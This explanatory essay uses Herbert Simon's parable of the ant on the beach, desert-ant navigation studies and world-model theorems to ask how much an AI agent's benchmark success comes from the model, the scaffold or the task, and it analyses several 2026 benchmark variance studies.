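# Herbert Simon's ant on the beach and the question of where AI agency lies

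## What did Simon claim with the ant on the beach?

Herbert Simon, an American economist, psychologist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, used a parable about an ant to explain where complicated behaviour comes from. An ant walks home across a beach, and its path bends so often that it is hard to describe as a geometric figure. Simon argued that the path is complicated because the beach is, and that the ant itself may be quite simple. He then proposed the same about human thought. The parable opens the third chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969; third edition 1996). The chapter began as one of his lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in spring 1968.

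The question has arisen again with AI agents, programs in which a trained neural network works on a task through a layer of ordinary software. When such a program does something clever or alarming, an observer may attribute it to the network, the software or the task. The correct explanation matters for predicting what the program will do in other settings.

### The path and the hypothesis

In Simon's parable, an ant veers right to climb a steep little dune at a slant, goes around a pebble, and stops to exchange information with another ant. To avoid attributing human purposes to it, Simon shows a friend an unlabeled sketch of its path. The sketch could show the track of an expert skier on a rocky slope, a sloop sailing upwind between shoals, or even a student's search for a proof in geometry. Any of these would produce a jagged line that tends towards a goal.

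The ant's path is not straight because the ant cannot foresee the obstacles on its way home. Simon writes that it has "a general sense of where home lies", but it deals with each obstacle on arrival, feeling for a way over or around and giving little thought to the next one. This makes it easy to trap in a long detour. On this account, the ant brings to the beach a rough bearing and a few ways of getting past obstacles.

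Simon then imagines building an automaton about the size of an ant, with similar legs and senses and a handful of rules, such as climbing steep slopes obliquely and going round impassable obstacles. He asks how different its behaviour would be from the ant's. He thought such a machine was feasible, apart from the miniature parts. Grey Walter had long since built an electromechanical "turtle" that explored a room by touch and returned to its nest to recharge its batteries. *The Psychology of Thinking*, an earlier text of the chapter, also mentions goal-seeking automata under construction in Marvin Minsky's laboratory. By 1996, Simon could cite robots with modest vision roaming several laboratories.

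From this he hypothesises that an ant, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple," and that the complexity an observer sees in its behaviour over time is "largely a reflection of the complexity of the environment". The words "viewed as" and "largely" both qualify the claim. Simon insists that the hypothesis is empirical, however plausible or implausible it seems. The way to test it is to credit the ant with a few simple properties and see whether they account for its behaviour "in the given or similar environments". They must still do so after the pebbles are moved, because a machine that only replayed a recording of the ant's steps would pass a test based on one path on one beach.

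### Inner and outer environment

Simon introduced the ideas behind this in his first chapter, on artefacts. He suggests that an artefact is a meeting point between an "inner environment", its own substance and organisation, and an "outer environment", the surroundings in which it works. Its goal links the two. A clock's goal is to tell the time, and whether it does so depends on both its works and its location. A sundial is more useful in Phoenix than in Boston, and useless in an Arctic winter. A ship's chronometer needs delicate properties that a mantelpiece clock can do without, because a ship rolls and pitches. Simon extends the scheme to anything that has adapted to its situation, so a theory of the bird divides into inner and outer environments just as a theory of the aeroplane does.

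The division helps with prediction, because someone who knows a system's goal and outer environment can predict much about it while knowing little about its inner workings. Anyone who knows that Arctic animals live in snow, hunt one another by sight and adapt through natural selection can guess that many will be white, with hardly any knowledge of their biology. Economists similarly predict how a profit-maximising firm will change its prices after a new sales tax, without looking into how the firm makes decisions. Systems with very different inner workings can therefore behave in much the same way, as birds and aeroplanes do, or clocks driven by weights and clocks driven by batteries.

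Simon grants that ants are demonstrably complex at the level of cells and molecules. He calls the ant simple as a behaving system, meaning that simple rules connect what it meets with what it does. The automaton has no cells, so if it gets home by the same manoeuvres, the cellular detail was largely irrelevant to the journey. Finding more kinds of molecule in the ant would therefore not refute his claim.

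But adaptation is never perfect, and where it fails the inner environment begins to "show through". A bridge in ordinary use behaves as a level surface for vehicles, and we learn how strong its materials are only when it is overloaded. Similarly, when an electric motor has to reverse faster than its construction allows, we learn something about that construction. In a benign environment, Simon says, we learn from the motor only what it had to do. So an observer who wants to know what is inside a system should watch it under strain, which is the counterpart to the claim about ants.

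### From ants to people

Simon states the hypothesis for ants, then repeats it for people. "Human beings, viewed as behaving systems, are quite simple," he writes, and the apparent complexity of their behavior largely reflects their surroundings. The earlier text has "a man" instead of "human beings". The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1975) complained that Simon had gone, with "a single stroke of the pen", from the irrelevance of an ant's microscopic details to the irrelevance of a person's whole inner environment.

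That overstates Simon's claim, which he hedges twice. First, he restricts the discussion to thinking and sets aside the person "equipped with glands and viscera". He says he believes the hypothesis holds for the whole person too, but that it is more prudent to begin with cognition alone. Weizenbaum quotes the belief and leaves out the rest of the sentence. The second hedge concerns memory. People carry "a great furniture of information", and Simon proposes to treat this store less as part of the organism than as part of the environment to which the organism adapts. This move is disputable, and much of his argument depends on it. With memory outside, only the machinery that searches, compares and stores remains inside, and Simon claims that only a few properties of this machinery limit how well thought can adapt to a problem. He calls everything else in thinking artificial, in the sense that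 people learn it and can improve it.

### DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

Simon's main evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had used to study thinking, and that Simon took up with his long-time collaborator Allen Newell. Each letter in a sum stands for a different digit, and the solver must find the digits that make the sum correct, given only that D is 5.

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
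--------
  ROBERT
```

There are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to assign ten digits to ten letters. At a tenth of a second each, a program would need about a hundred hours to test them all (Simon wrote ten, apparently a slip), or about ten hours if D's digit is fixed. People often solve the puzzle, even though a person spending a minute on each assignment would need years to test them all and would lose track long before the end.

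One way to solve the puzzle is to assign digits one letter at a time, working from the right, and check for contradictions along the way. D is 5, so the last column gives 5 + 5 = 10, and T must be 0. Trying T = 1 and seeing it fail rules out all 8! (40,320) ways of completing that assignment. Next comes L. If L is 1, the second column from the right, with its carried 1, makes R equal to 3. But the leftmost column requires R to be at least 5, so L can't be 1. Simon counts 68 branches in the full search tree, and ten minutes with paper and pencil should be enough.

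A better strategy abandons the right-to-left order and goes wherever the sum leaves least freedom:

- The last column makes T = 0 and carries 1. The next column then makes R equal to 2L + 1, give or take a carried ten, so R is odd. On the far left R is 5 plus G, so R is more than 5. That leaves 7 or 9.
- In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O again. This can happen only if E is 0 or 9, and T has already taken 0. So E is 9, and R is 7.
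- The column A + A = E now forces A = 4 with a carried 1, and that carry forces 2L + 1 = 17, so L is 8.
- Only 1, 2, 3 and 6 remain, for N, B, O and G. The leftmost column gives G = 1, and a moment's trial gives N = 6, B = 3 and O = 2.

The solver reaches the sum, 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970, with almost no searching. Simon notes that a similar puzzle, CROSS + ROADS = DANGER, takes more trial and error.

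Simon argues that once a solver has settled on a strategy, the course of the search depends only on the structure of the problem. A solver working from the right tries T before L because of where the letters stand, just as the ant turns left because of where the pebble lies. Someone watching might well work out which strategy the solver was using. Mistakes and recoveries might show how much the solver can hold in mind and how accurately, and the timing might show how fast the elementary steps run. With luck, the watcher might even find out which strategies this person is able to learn, but would learn almost nothing about the solver's neurons.

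The sum does not determine the strategy used to solve it. Simon reports that subjects vary in their strategies, with those more at home in mathematics using more sophisticated ones. He can still call the solvers simple because strategies are learned and stored in memory, which he counts as part of the environment. He accepts that, insofar as behaviour depends on learned technique, knowledge of it is "sociological in nature rather than psychological".

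### The few limits inside

The limits that these experiments reveal are mostly limits of memory. Solvers forget where they are, which digits they have tried, and which of their assignments were only provisional. Simon finds a similar limit in studies of concept learning, where subjects see cards that vary in properties such as colour, shape and size, and must work out which single property defines the experimenter's concept. A solver who kept perfect track could rule out about half of the remaining candidates with every card. People who have four seconds a card and no paper take far longer. Simon predicts that they could use the efficient method in their heads if they were taught it and given twenty or thirty seconds a card, though he had not run the experiment.

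Simon measures the limits of memory in chunks, which are the largest familiar pieces of the material. CAT is one chunk to a reader of English, while the nonsense syllable QUV is three. He estimates that short-term memory holds about seven chunks, but only about two if almost any other task interrupts, and that moving a new chunk into long-term memory takes about eight seconds. He bases the eight-second figure partly on old data that he recalculated. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who memorised nonsense syllables in the nineteenth century, testing only himself, needed some ten to twelve seconds for each, and college students in experiments of the 1930s needed ten to fifteen. When the experimenters showed the syllables twice as fast, the students needed more trials, but the total learning time stayed about the same. Simon claims only that this time is roughly constant, to within perhaps a factor of two.

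Chess masters appear to exceed these limits because they remember familiar patterns of pieces as single chunks. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds. Masters could then rebuild it, twenty pieces or more, almost without error, while weak players could place hardly any. When the same number of pieces were scattered at random, the masters did only slightly better than beginners, so their advantage did not come from a special gift for visual imagery. Simon took this as further support because the patterns are learned. A critic could fairly reply that knowing these patterns is what makes someone a master.

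The list of limits is also incomplete. In work on mental multiplication from Simon's own laboratory, the arithmetic steps and the storing of intermediate results took up perhaps half of people's time, and much of the rest seemed to go on fetching numbers from memory and putting them in place. Simon allows that other experiments may reveal other parameters. He concludes that psychologists should not look for complex laws in situations "where the behavior is truly simple and only its environment is complex", but he leaves it to them to recognise such situations.

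### Model, scaffold and task environment

Simon had two places to look for the source of behaviour, but an AI agent has three: the model, the scaffold and the task environment. The *model* is the trained neural network alone, with its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) fixed. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls. The *scaffold*, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, keeps its notes and decides when to retry or stop. An *AI agent* is the model and scaffold together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of "the harness and the model working together". The *task environment* is the problem and the surroundings in which the agent acts.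 These engineering definitions don't draw on Simon, but they raise his difficulty over memory, because the scaffold's notes are part of the agent yet reach the model from outside, like everything else in its prompt.

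## When does a complicated path come from a simple agent?

One winding path doesn't show that an ant is simple, because very different ants could have left it. An ant following the few rules that Simon gave his automaton might leave the same track as an ant that knew every pebble on the beach and planned its whole route in advance, if that track happens to be the best way home.

Changing the beach can show whether an ant knows the layout in advance. Suppose someone builds a horseshoe-shaped ridge of sand in front of the nest, with its open end facing the returning ant. An ant that deals with each obstacle only on reaching it will walk in, meet the far wall and have to feel its way out. An ant that could see or remember the whole ridge would go around it. Simon's remark that the ant is easy to trap in detours is therefore a prediction about other beaches, and an ant that regularly avoided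 such traps would be evidence against it.

The other test is to put a different creature on the same beach. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Simon expects that a second small animal with its home in the same place "might well follow a very similar path". If it does, the beach explains the shape of the track. Both animals might still be complicated in ways that made no difference on that beach, so running both tests helps. In *Models of Environment*, an essay on Simon's method, the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski describes the inner architecture as the part that stays the same across many environments. An observer can find that part only by looking at more than one environment.

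### Desert ants on stilts

Biologists have done experiments of this sort on real ants. The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* scavenges on the salt pans of North Africa. *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* describes how it wanders out on a tortuous path and, once it has found food, heads directly for the nest. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* gives the range of these trips as up to 1,200 metres. The ant finds its way back by path integration, keeping a running total of the directions and distances it has walked. An ant that ends up three metres east and four metres north of the nest is five metres from home, and it needs only that total to get back, whatever route it took. It reads direction from the sun and the polarisation of skylight.

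To find out how it measures distance, Wittlinger (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, working with Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf, altered the length of the ants' legs. The ants first learned to walk ten metres along a straight metal channel from their nest to a feeder. The experimenters caught them at the feeder, glued pig bristles to the legs of some as stilts, and cut the legs of others down to stumps. They gave each ant a piece of food and released it in a parallel channel. An ant that reaches the place where it expects the nest makes a U-turn and starts pacing back and forth, so the experimenters could see how far it thought it had to go. With 25 ants in each group, the median distances were:

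| Legs on the way home | Changed at the feeder | Retested after going out on the changed legs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.20 m | not applicable |
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The retest supports some kind of step counter, because the errors vanished once the ants had walked out and back on the same altered legs. Timing can't explain the overshoot, since the ants on stilts walked slightly slower than normal ants and still went much further. The numbers fit less well for stilts than for stumps, because the stilts lengthened the stride by only about 14 per cent but the walk by half. Wittlinger and his colleagues closed most of that gap by assuming a running speed of 0.48 metres a second, well above the 0.29 they had measured. A later paper, *Two distance memories in desert ants*, describes a second odometer that uses the movement of the ground across the ant's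 eye.

The ants differed, but their surroundings and the location of their home were the same, and they stopped almost ten metres apart. The channel had no pebbles or dunes to account for the difference. The result hardly refutes Simon, though, because he allowed his ant a general sense of where home lies. Path integration supplies that sense with a compass, a distance gauge and a running sum, which an engineer could easily build into a small robot. It also works on uneven ground. After walking over a series of hills, the ants still judge the way home accurately, although climbing makes the walked distance longer than the straight-line distance they need.

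The ants do count against a looser use of the parable, which takes any intricate path as a sign of an intricate environment. Their outward route winds across nearly featureless ground, so obstacles cannot explain most of its bends, which probably come from the way the ant searches. The homeward route is almost straight, yet it depends on the ant's most elaborate navigation. Anyone who judged the ant's inner workings by the shape of its track would wrongly conclude that the outward journey required the more complex navigation.

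### A beach with a history

In Simon's parable, wind and waves shape the beach. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins extends the parable in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) by having ants shape it too. After a storm wipes the beach clean, generations of ants search it for food over a few months, leaving short-lived chemical trails and shifting grains of sand as they walk. Routes to good food sources attract more ants, and the heavy traffic gradually wears these routes into lasting roads. An observer who then watches one ant sees it visit every likely spot more efficiently than its ancestors did, and might conclude that ants have become cleverer. Hutchins says it is "just the same dumb sort of ant", reacting in the same way to a beach that its ancestors changed.

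The test still works here, because the ant would lose its efficiency if a researcher put it on a freshly swept beach. But the environment now includes the stored results of earlier ants' searches, which help guide the ant, so crediting the beach also means crediting the colony. Hutchins thinks people are almost always in this position, because they think in surroundings that other people have made.

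### What a far-sighted agent has to know

Simon's ant can be simple partly because it has one destination and deals with one obstacle at a time. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent with more varied and distant goals must know much more. They argue against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal copy of it. Brooks's proposal is similar to Simon's view of the ant.

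The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent has at least two actions, the probability of each outcome stays fixed over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal can be an instruction to reach some state now, next or eventually, a sequence of such instructions, or a choice between sequences. The goal's depth, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent is competent if, on every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. This definition doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained. A world model here is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

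The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 30 per cent of the time. We give the robot the goal of pushing the door ten times and having it open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and the goal requires its first action to commit it to one of the two. When *r* is 2, "at most" has a 38 per cent chance of success, so a good agent chooses "more than". When *r* is 3, "at most" has a 65 per cent chance, so the agent switches. The switch comes at the median number of openings, which is three in ten pushes, and so it reveals how often the door opens. Repeating this for other states and actions yields the whole model.

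An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which blurs the estimate. If *P* is the true probability, Richens and colleagues show that the error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door, with δ at 0.1, this comes to about 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore know their surroundings more accurately.

None of this holds for myopic agents, which care only about the state that immediately follows their action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If pushing is more likely to work than pulling, the robot should push, whether a push succeeds three times in ten or nine times in ten. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect myopic agent put no useful bounds on these probabilities, so this kind of questioning can't extract a world model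 from it.

Simon's ant is close to that case. Its home may be distant, but it can get there with a rough bearing and some local rules, and it doesn't need to be good at anything else on the beach. Simon's hypothesis is safest for behaviour that is narrow or short-sighted in this way. An agent that reliably pursues many long-range goals in a complicated world has to contain a good deal of information about that world. It might still be fairly simple if the world's regularities allow a compact description, since the theorem guarantees that the agent's model is accurate, not that it is large. Otherwise, the complexity of its behaviour still reflects the environment, as Simon said, but the agent is not simple, because it contains a complex model of that environment.

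It is less clear how many real agents meet the conditions. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on imperfect agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. For any fixed standard, such an agent will fall below it on some goal at some depth. They propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, because a web task may depend on a single step such as logging in, and an agent can succeed while being wrong about much else. The check compares the agent's estimate with the true probability, so it is of little use where that probability is unknown. Richens and colleagues had already tried their own method on agents that broke the assumption, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, yet the recovered model was accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered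 deeper goals.

Two other assumptions, that the agent sees its whole environment and that it acts deterministically, matter less. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes each of them, though its proof for agents that act partly at random needs δ to be below one half. In all these versions, the theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but it doesn't settle whether the agent plans with it.

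A related theorem comes closer to the case of moving the pebbles on the ant's beach. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered agents that keep making good decisions when someone intervenes to change how the environment's variables behave. They proved that an agent able to cope with a large enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Their method again finds the point at which the agent's decision flips, this time as the mixture of interventions varies. The theorem covers only decisions that do not alter the environment, such as a diagnosis from a scan, so it would not apply to a walking ant.

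### Does learned knowledge belong to the beach?

Simon could reply that a learned world model sits in memory, which he counts as part of the environment. This protects the hypothesis, but if everything a person has learned is part of the environment, then no feat of skill, however intricate, can count as evidence against the person's simplicity.

With knowledge set aside, the hypothesis still has a testable implication, which is that the same few limits should appear whatever people are thinking about. De Groot's chess experiment can serve as a test because scattering the pieces changed the environment, which corresponds to the beach. If the masters had kept their advantage, Simon would have had to admit that they had a special capacity. They lost it, so the narrower hypothesis passed the test. But it concerns how people in general learn and search, and it doesn't explain why a master finds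 a move that a beginner misses.

Hutchins's trails suggest a better boundary for that purpose. A trail and a memory both store the results of earlier searching, but the ant leaves its trail behind when it moves on, while a chess master who moves to another city plays as well as before. Someone who wants to predict what an agent will do on the next beach therefore has good reason to count whatever it takes along as part of the agent. Simon was looking for laws of thinking that hold for everyone, so it made sense for him to set individual knowledge aside. Problems arise when people use his boundary to predict what a particular agent will do in a new environment.

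### Training data as the beach

Language models raise the same problem. On one reading of the parable, the ant is the machine during training and the beach is the huge body of text it crosses. The machine follows a very simple routine, repeatedly guessing the next word and adjusting its weights, and any complexity in the outcome comes from the text. This seems right as an account of training, but only the training procedure is simple on this account. The model that people use afterwards is the set of weights the procedure produces, which is enormously complex.

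Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also emphasize the text. They argue that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use information that others have gathered, and are not agents in the making. On their account, a person who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants. They cite *The Sciences of the Artificial* for its view of social institutions as artificial systems, but do not use the ant. Co-author Cosma Shalizi goes further in a commentary, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (2025). He describes a language model as a device for sampling from the distribution of text people have put online, without even the kind of goal a thermostat has. *AI as Social Technology* (2026) repeats that seeing large models as self-motivated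 agents in the making is a category error.

We can test this view by changing the beach, which here means giving a model tasks unlike those in its training data. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. The opposing view starts from the fact that a model uses its weights on each new task without having the training text available. If those weights hold general structure and not just common phrases, the model should sometimes succeed where the training text contains no answer to copy.

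In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so the maximum number of pairs would grow barely faster than *n*. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture (OpenAI, 2026). The model's proof gives arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. As The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* explains, this means about one per cent more pairs per point each time the number of points doubles, whereas the conjecture allowed virtually no such gain.

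No training text could have contained this result, because nobody had found it. But in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom and seven other mathematicians trace its main ingredients to earlier work in algebraic number theory. Erdős's grid comes from one particular number system. The natural way to generalise it is to pick another system, keep it fixed and take ever larger sets of points, but Sawin shows that this only recovers Erdős's bound. The model instead used a sequence of ever more complicated number systems. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had thought of this while looking for a counterexample himself, but it struck him as a "very scary dynamic" that often fails.

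The nine differ over how much originality this took. Timothy Gowers suspects that an expert would have needed only a few short hints to find the proof, while Arul Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if it had looked for one, but nobody had a particular reason to. She also points out that a single success leaves out the many wrong proofs AI has offered, so the case is weak evidence of how reliable models are on unfamiliar problems.

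Some of this is consistent with the view of Farrell and colleagues, who expected large models to reveal unprecedented connections between people's ideas. It is harder to reconcile with Shalizi's claim that the models are not reasoning systems of any sort. Most experts believed the conjecture, yet Alon and colleagues report that the model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to refute it, and worked methodically once it had found the crucial idea. Its training text supplied the tools, much as games and books supply a chess master's patterns, but the model had to select and combine them for a problem that no one had solved with them. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose and says it had no specialised scaffold to guide its search through proof strategies.

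## How much of an AI agent's success comes from the model, the scaffold or the task?

A scaffold can also succeed without any model. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, built programs that play a noisy version of Battleship on an eight-by-eight board. The player has 40 shots to hit all 14 ship squares and can ask up to 15 questions about where the ships are, but about one report in ten is wrong.

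Jung and Son's simplest program keeps 500 guesses at the layout, updates them as reports come in, and fires at the square most likely to hold a ship. It won 50.0 per cent of 54 games. They then added a planning layer, which looks one move ahead and picks the shot or question that should narrow the possibilities most, and the win rate rose to 74.1 per cent. Neither program calls a language model. Jung and Son also let language models choose every move without the guess-tracking or planning code. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini won 77.8 per cent of its games, the smaller gpt-5-nano won 29.6 per cent, and Llama-4-Scout, which answers without reasoning first, won none.

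The confidence intervals for Jung and Son's first two programs overlap slightly, since one runs up to 62.9 per cent and the other starts at 61.1, although Jung and Son describe them as non-overlapping. The gain is still probably real, because chance alone would seldom produce 40 wins against 27. Wins fell back to 53.7 per cent when Jung and Son added two more layers, one that detects when play is going badly and one that uses a small language model to revise the plan. They changed the rules for asking questions at the same time, so the layers may not have caused the drop.

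The planning program and gpt-5-mini win at Battleship about equally often, so we can't tell from the win rate alone what sort of player is playing. We could tell them apart with a different game, because the program can play only Battleship.

This ambiguity can ruin a test meant to compare models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines the researchers' own test, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the answer, while the scoring checked the answer's form but not whether the records were right. The researchers then left those decisions to the model and checked the records against the true ones. Scores then ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for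 Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models.

### Nine scores

To separate the contributions, researchers can run several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, did this with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software that an agent has to repair. Their minimal scaffold puts the whole history into the prompt, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool. The improved one summarises older steps, offers fewer tools and retries after failures. The full one also checks the work at each step, notices when the agent is going in circles and can return it to an earlier state. These are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

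| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

A variance decomposition divides the differences among these scores by source. The overall average is 58.1. The full scaffold's average is 5.1 points above it and the minimal scaffold's is 4.9 below, while every model's average is less than a point from it. If models and scaffolds contributed separately, we could predict each score by adding the model's and the scaffold's deviations to the overall average. For GLM-5.1 in the full scaffold this gives 63.2, but it scored 65.5. The extra 2.3 points are interaction, meaning that this model and scaffold did better together than their separate averages would suggest.

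The squared deviations, summed over all nine scores, come to about 150 for the scaffold, 5 for the model and 16 for the interaction, a total of 171. Zhang, Xu and colleagues don't report these shares, but by this calculation the scaffold accounts for 88 per cent of the variance, the model for 3 per cent and the interaction for 9 per cent. The task has no share because every agent had the same 100 tasks.

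*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) reports that scores vary 7.8 times as much across scaffolds as across models. It also shows that both sides of that ratio include the interaction between scaffold and model.

The smaller differences may be noise. Each of the three models came first in one scaffold, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues take as a sign that model and scaffold interact, but no model led by more than 2.5 points, and each point is one task out of 100. The gain from the minimal to the full scaffold is less likely to be noise, because it was between 8.5 and 13 points for every model and appeared in both runs.

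### Evidence that the model matters more

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after more than 25,000 runs. They put GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B into two scaffolds and gave them tasks in eight scientific domains, from running molecular simulations to identifying the metals dissolved in a sample. They tested each model's knowledge and reasoning in each domain with separate questions, then fitted a statistical model that predicts success from these abilities, the task and the scaffold. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the variance the statistical model explained, the environment and the scope of the task for 30.1 per cent, and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent.

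The researchers attribute the 41.4 per cent to the base model. But they measured reasoning separately in each domain, so the figure also reflects how well each model suits each domain.

They also labelled the steps at which an agent proposed a hypothesis, tested it, gathered evidence or changed its mind. The agent gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68 per cent of the records, and it revised a belief because a result contradicted it in only 26 per cent. The pattern was much the same whether the task was to follow a known procedure or to work out something hidden. In Simon's terms, a habit that persists where it no longer works reveals the agent's inner environment.

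The habit varied a little with the task, since agents ignored evidence in 82 per cent of the procedural records and 60 per cent of those that called for testing hypotheses. It is also less certain that the habit comes from the model, because the researchers labelled records from only one of the two scaffolds. The other does not make the model write out its reasoning. In a further experiment, they gave agents part of a successful earlier run to start from. Even one or two steps helped with procedural work, but in the harder domains the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

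METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also found that elaborate scaffolds added little. In *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR's Nikola Jurkovic compared two commercial coding scaffolds with METR's general-purpose ones by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes about half the time. Jurkovic repeatedly resampled the results to see how often each scaffold had the longer time horizon. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple loop of acting and looking at the result in 50.7 per cent of the samples, no better than chance. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5 per cent, though that scaffold is more complicated and has several copies of the model propose and rate each action.

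These products may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them to work with a person, and METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though no user was present.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found a larger role for scaffolds in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on a range of tests. After they allowed for price and test difficulty, the choice of scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in accuracy than the choice of model did. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. However, more capable models usually cost more, so allowing for price removes some of the model's contribution. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one test, so their effects are hard to separate from the test's.

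### Why the shares disagree

The share of variance attributed to each factor depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. Each group found that the factor it had varied most explained most of the variance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately picked three models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and built three very different scaffolds. Ríos-García and colleagues used models of very unequal ability, and scaffolds that differ mainly in how the model writes down its actions. They also count tools as part of the environment, whereas Zhang, Xu and colleagues changed the selection of tools along with the scaffold.

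We can see how strong this effect is by adding an imaginary fourth model to the nine scores. Suppose it scores 30 points below GPT-5.4 in every scaffold, at 25.0, 28.5 and 33.5. The model's share of the variance rises from 3 per cent to 90, and the scaffold's falls from 88 per cent to 9. But the other three models score the same as before, and changing the scaffold helps them just as much.

The biologist Richard Lewontin's *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974) criticises attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. Such a division describes one population in its particular environments. If everyone moved to similar surroundings, the share due to genes would rise, although no gene would work any differently. Lewontin also argued that when causes work together, it may make no sense to ask how much each contributed. We can count the bricks that two people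 each lay, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't say how much of the wall is due to each. He thought biologists should find out how each genotype develops in each environment. For AI agents, the equivalent is the full table of scores, which contains more information than the percentages calculated from it.

Later studies fit Lewontin's argument. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on 54 benchmarks. About three-quarters of the variance in scores came from differences between benchmarks, some of which are much harder than others. After allowing for that, the range between models was about 45 points and the range between scaffolds about 9. A 30-point gap like the imaginary one is therefore quite ordinary among models this different. Wang and colleagues tested five open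 models with five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks and attributed about a quarter of the variance to the scaffold and its interaction with the model.

Even the measured interaction between one model and one scaffold depends on what else is in the sample. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), a comparison of ten models in seven scaffolds, GLM-5.3-Flash in the Goose scaffold scored 4.6 points higher than expected from the model's and the scaffold's separate averages. Leaving one other model out of the calculation reduced the difference to 1.9 points.

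Lewontin's second point, about causes that work together, is weaker if the effects of models and scaffolds mostly add up. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) gave each model and each scaffold an ability score and added the two to predict which coding tasks an agent would solve. They tested the method on pairings of models and scaffolds that they had left out of the data. Given one task that an agent solved and one that an agent failed, it gave the solved task a higher chance of success 93 per cent of the time on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 85 per cent for a method based only on task difficulty. Adding the scores therefore predicts success well, at least for the agents in their data, but Ge and colleagues warn that this may change as developers train models together with particular scaffolds.

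### Comparing a new scaffold with a second run

Most of these comparisons leave out how much an agent's results vary between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026) measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by rerunning agents. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in three scaffolds that programmers use: Claude Code, OpenCode and the very plain mini-SWE-agent. Rerunning the same agent typically changed the outcome of 13 per cent of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Switching the scaffold also changed 13 per cent, and switching the model changed 26 per cent.

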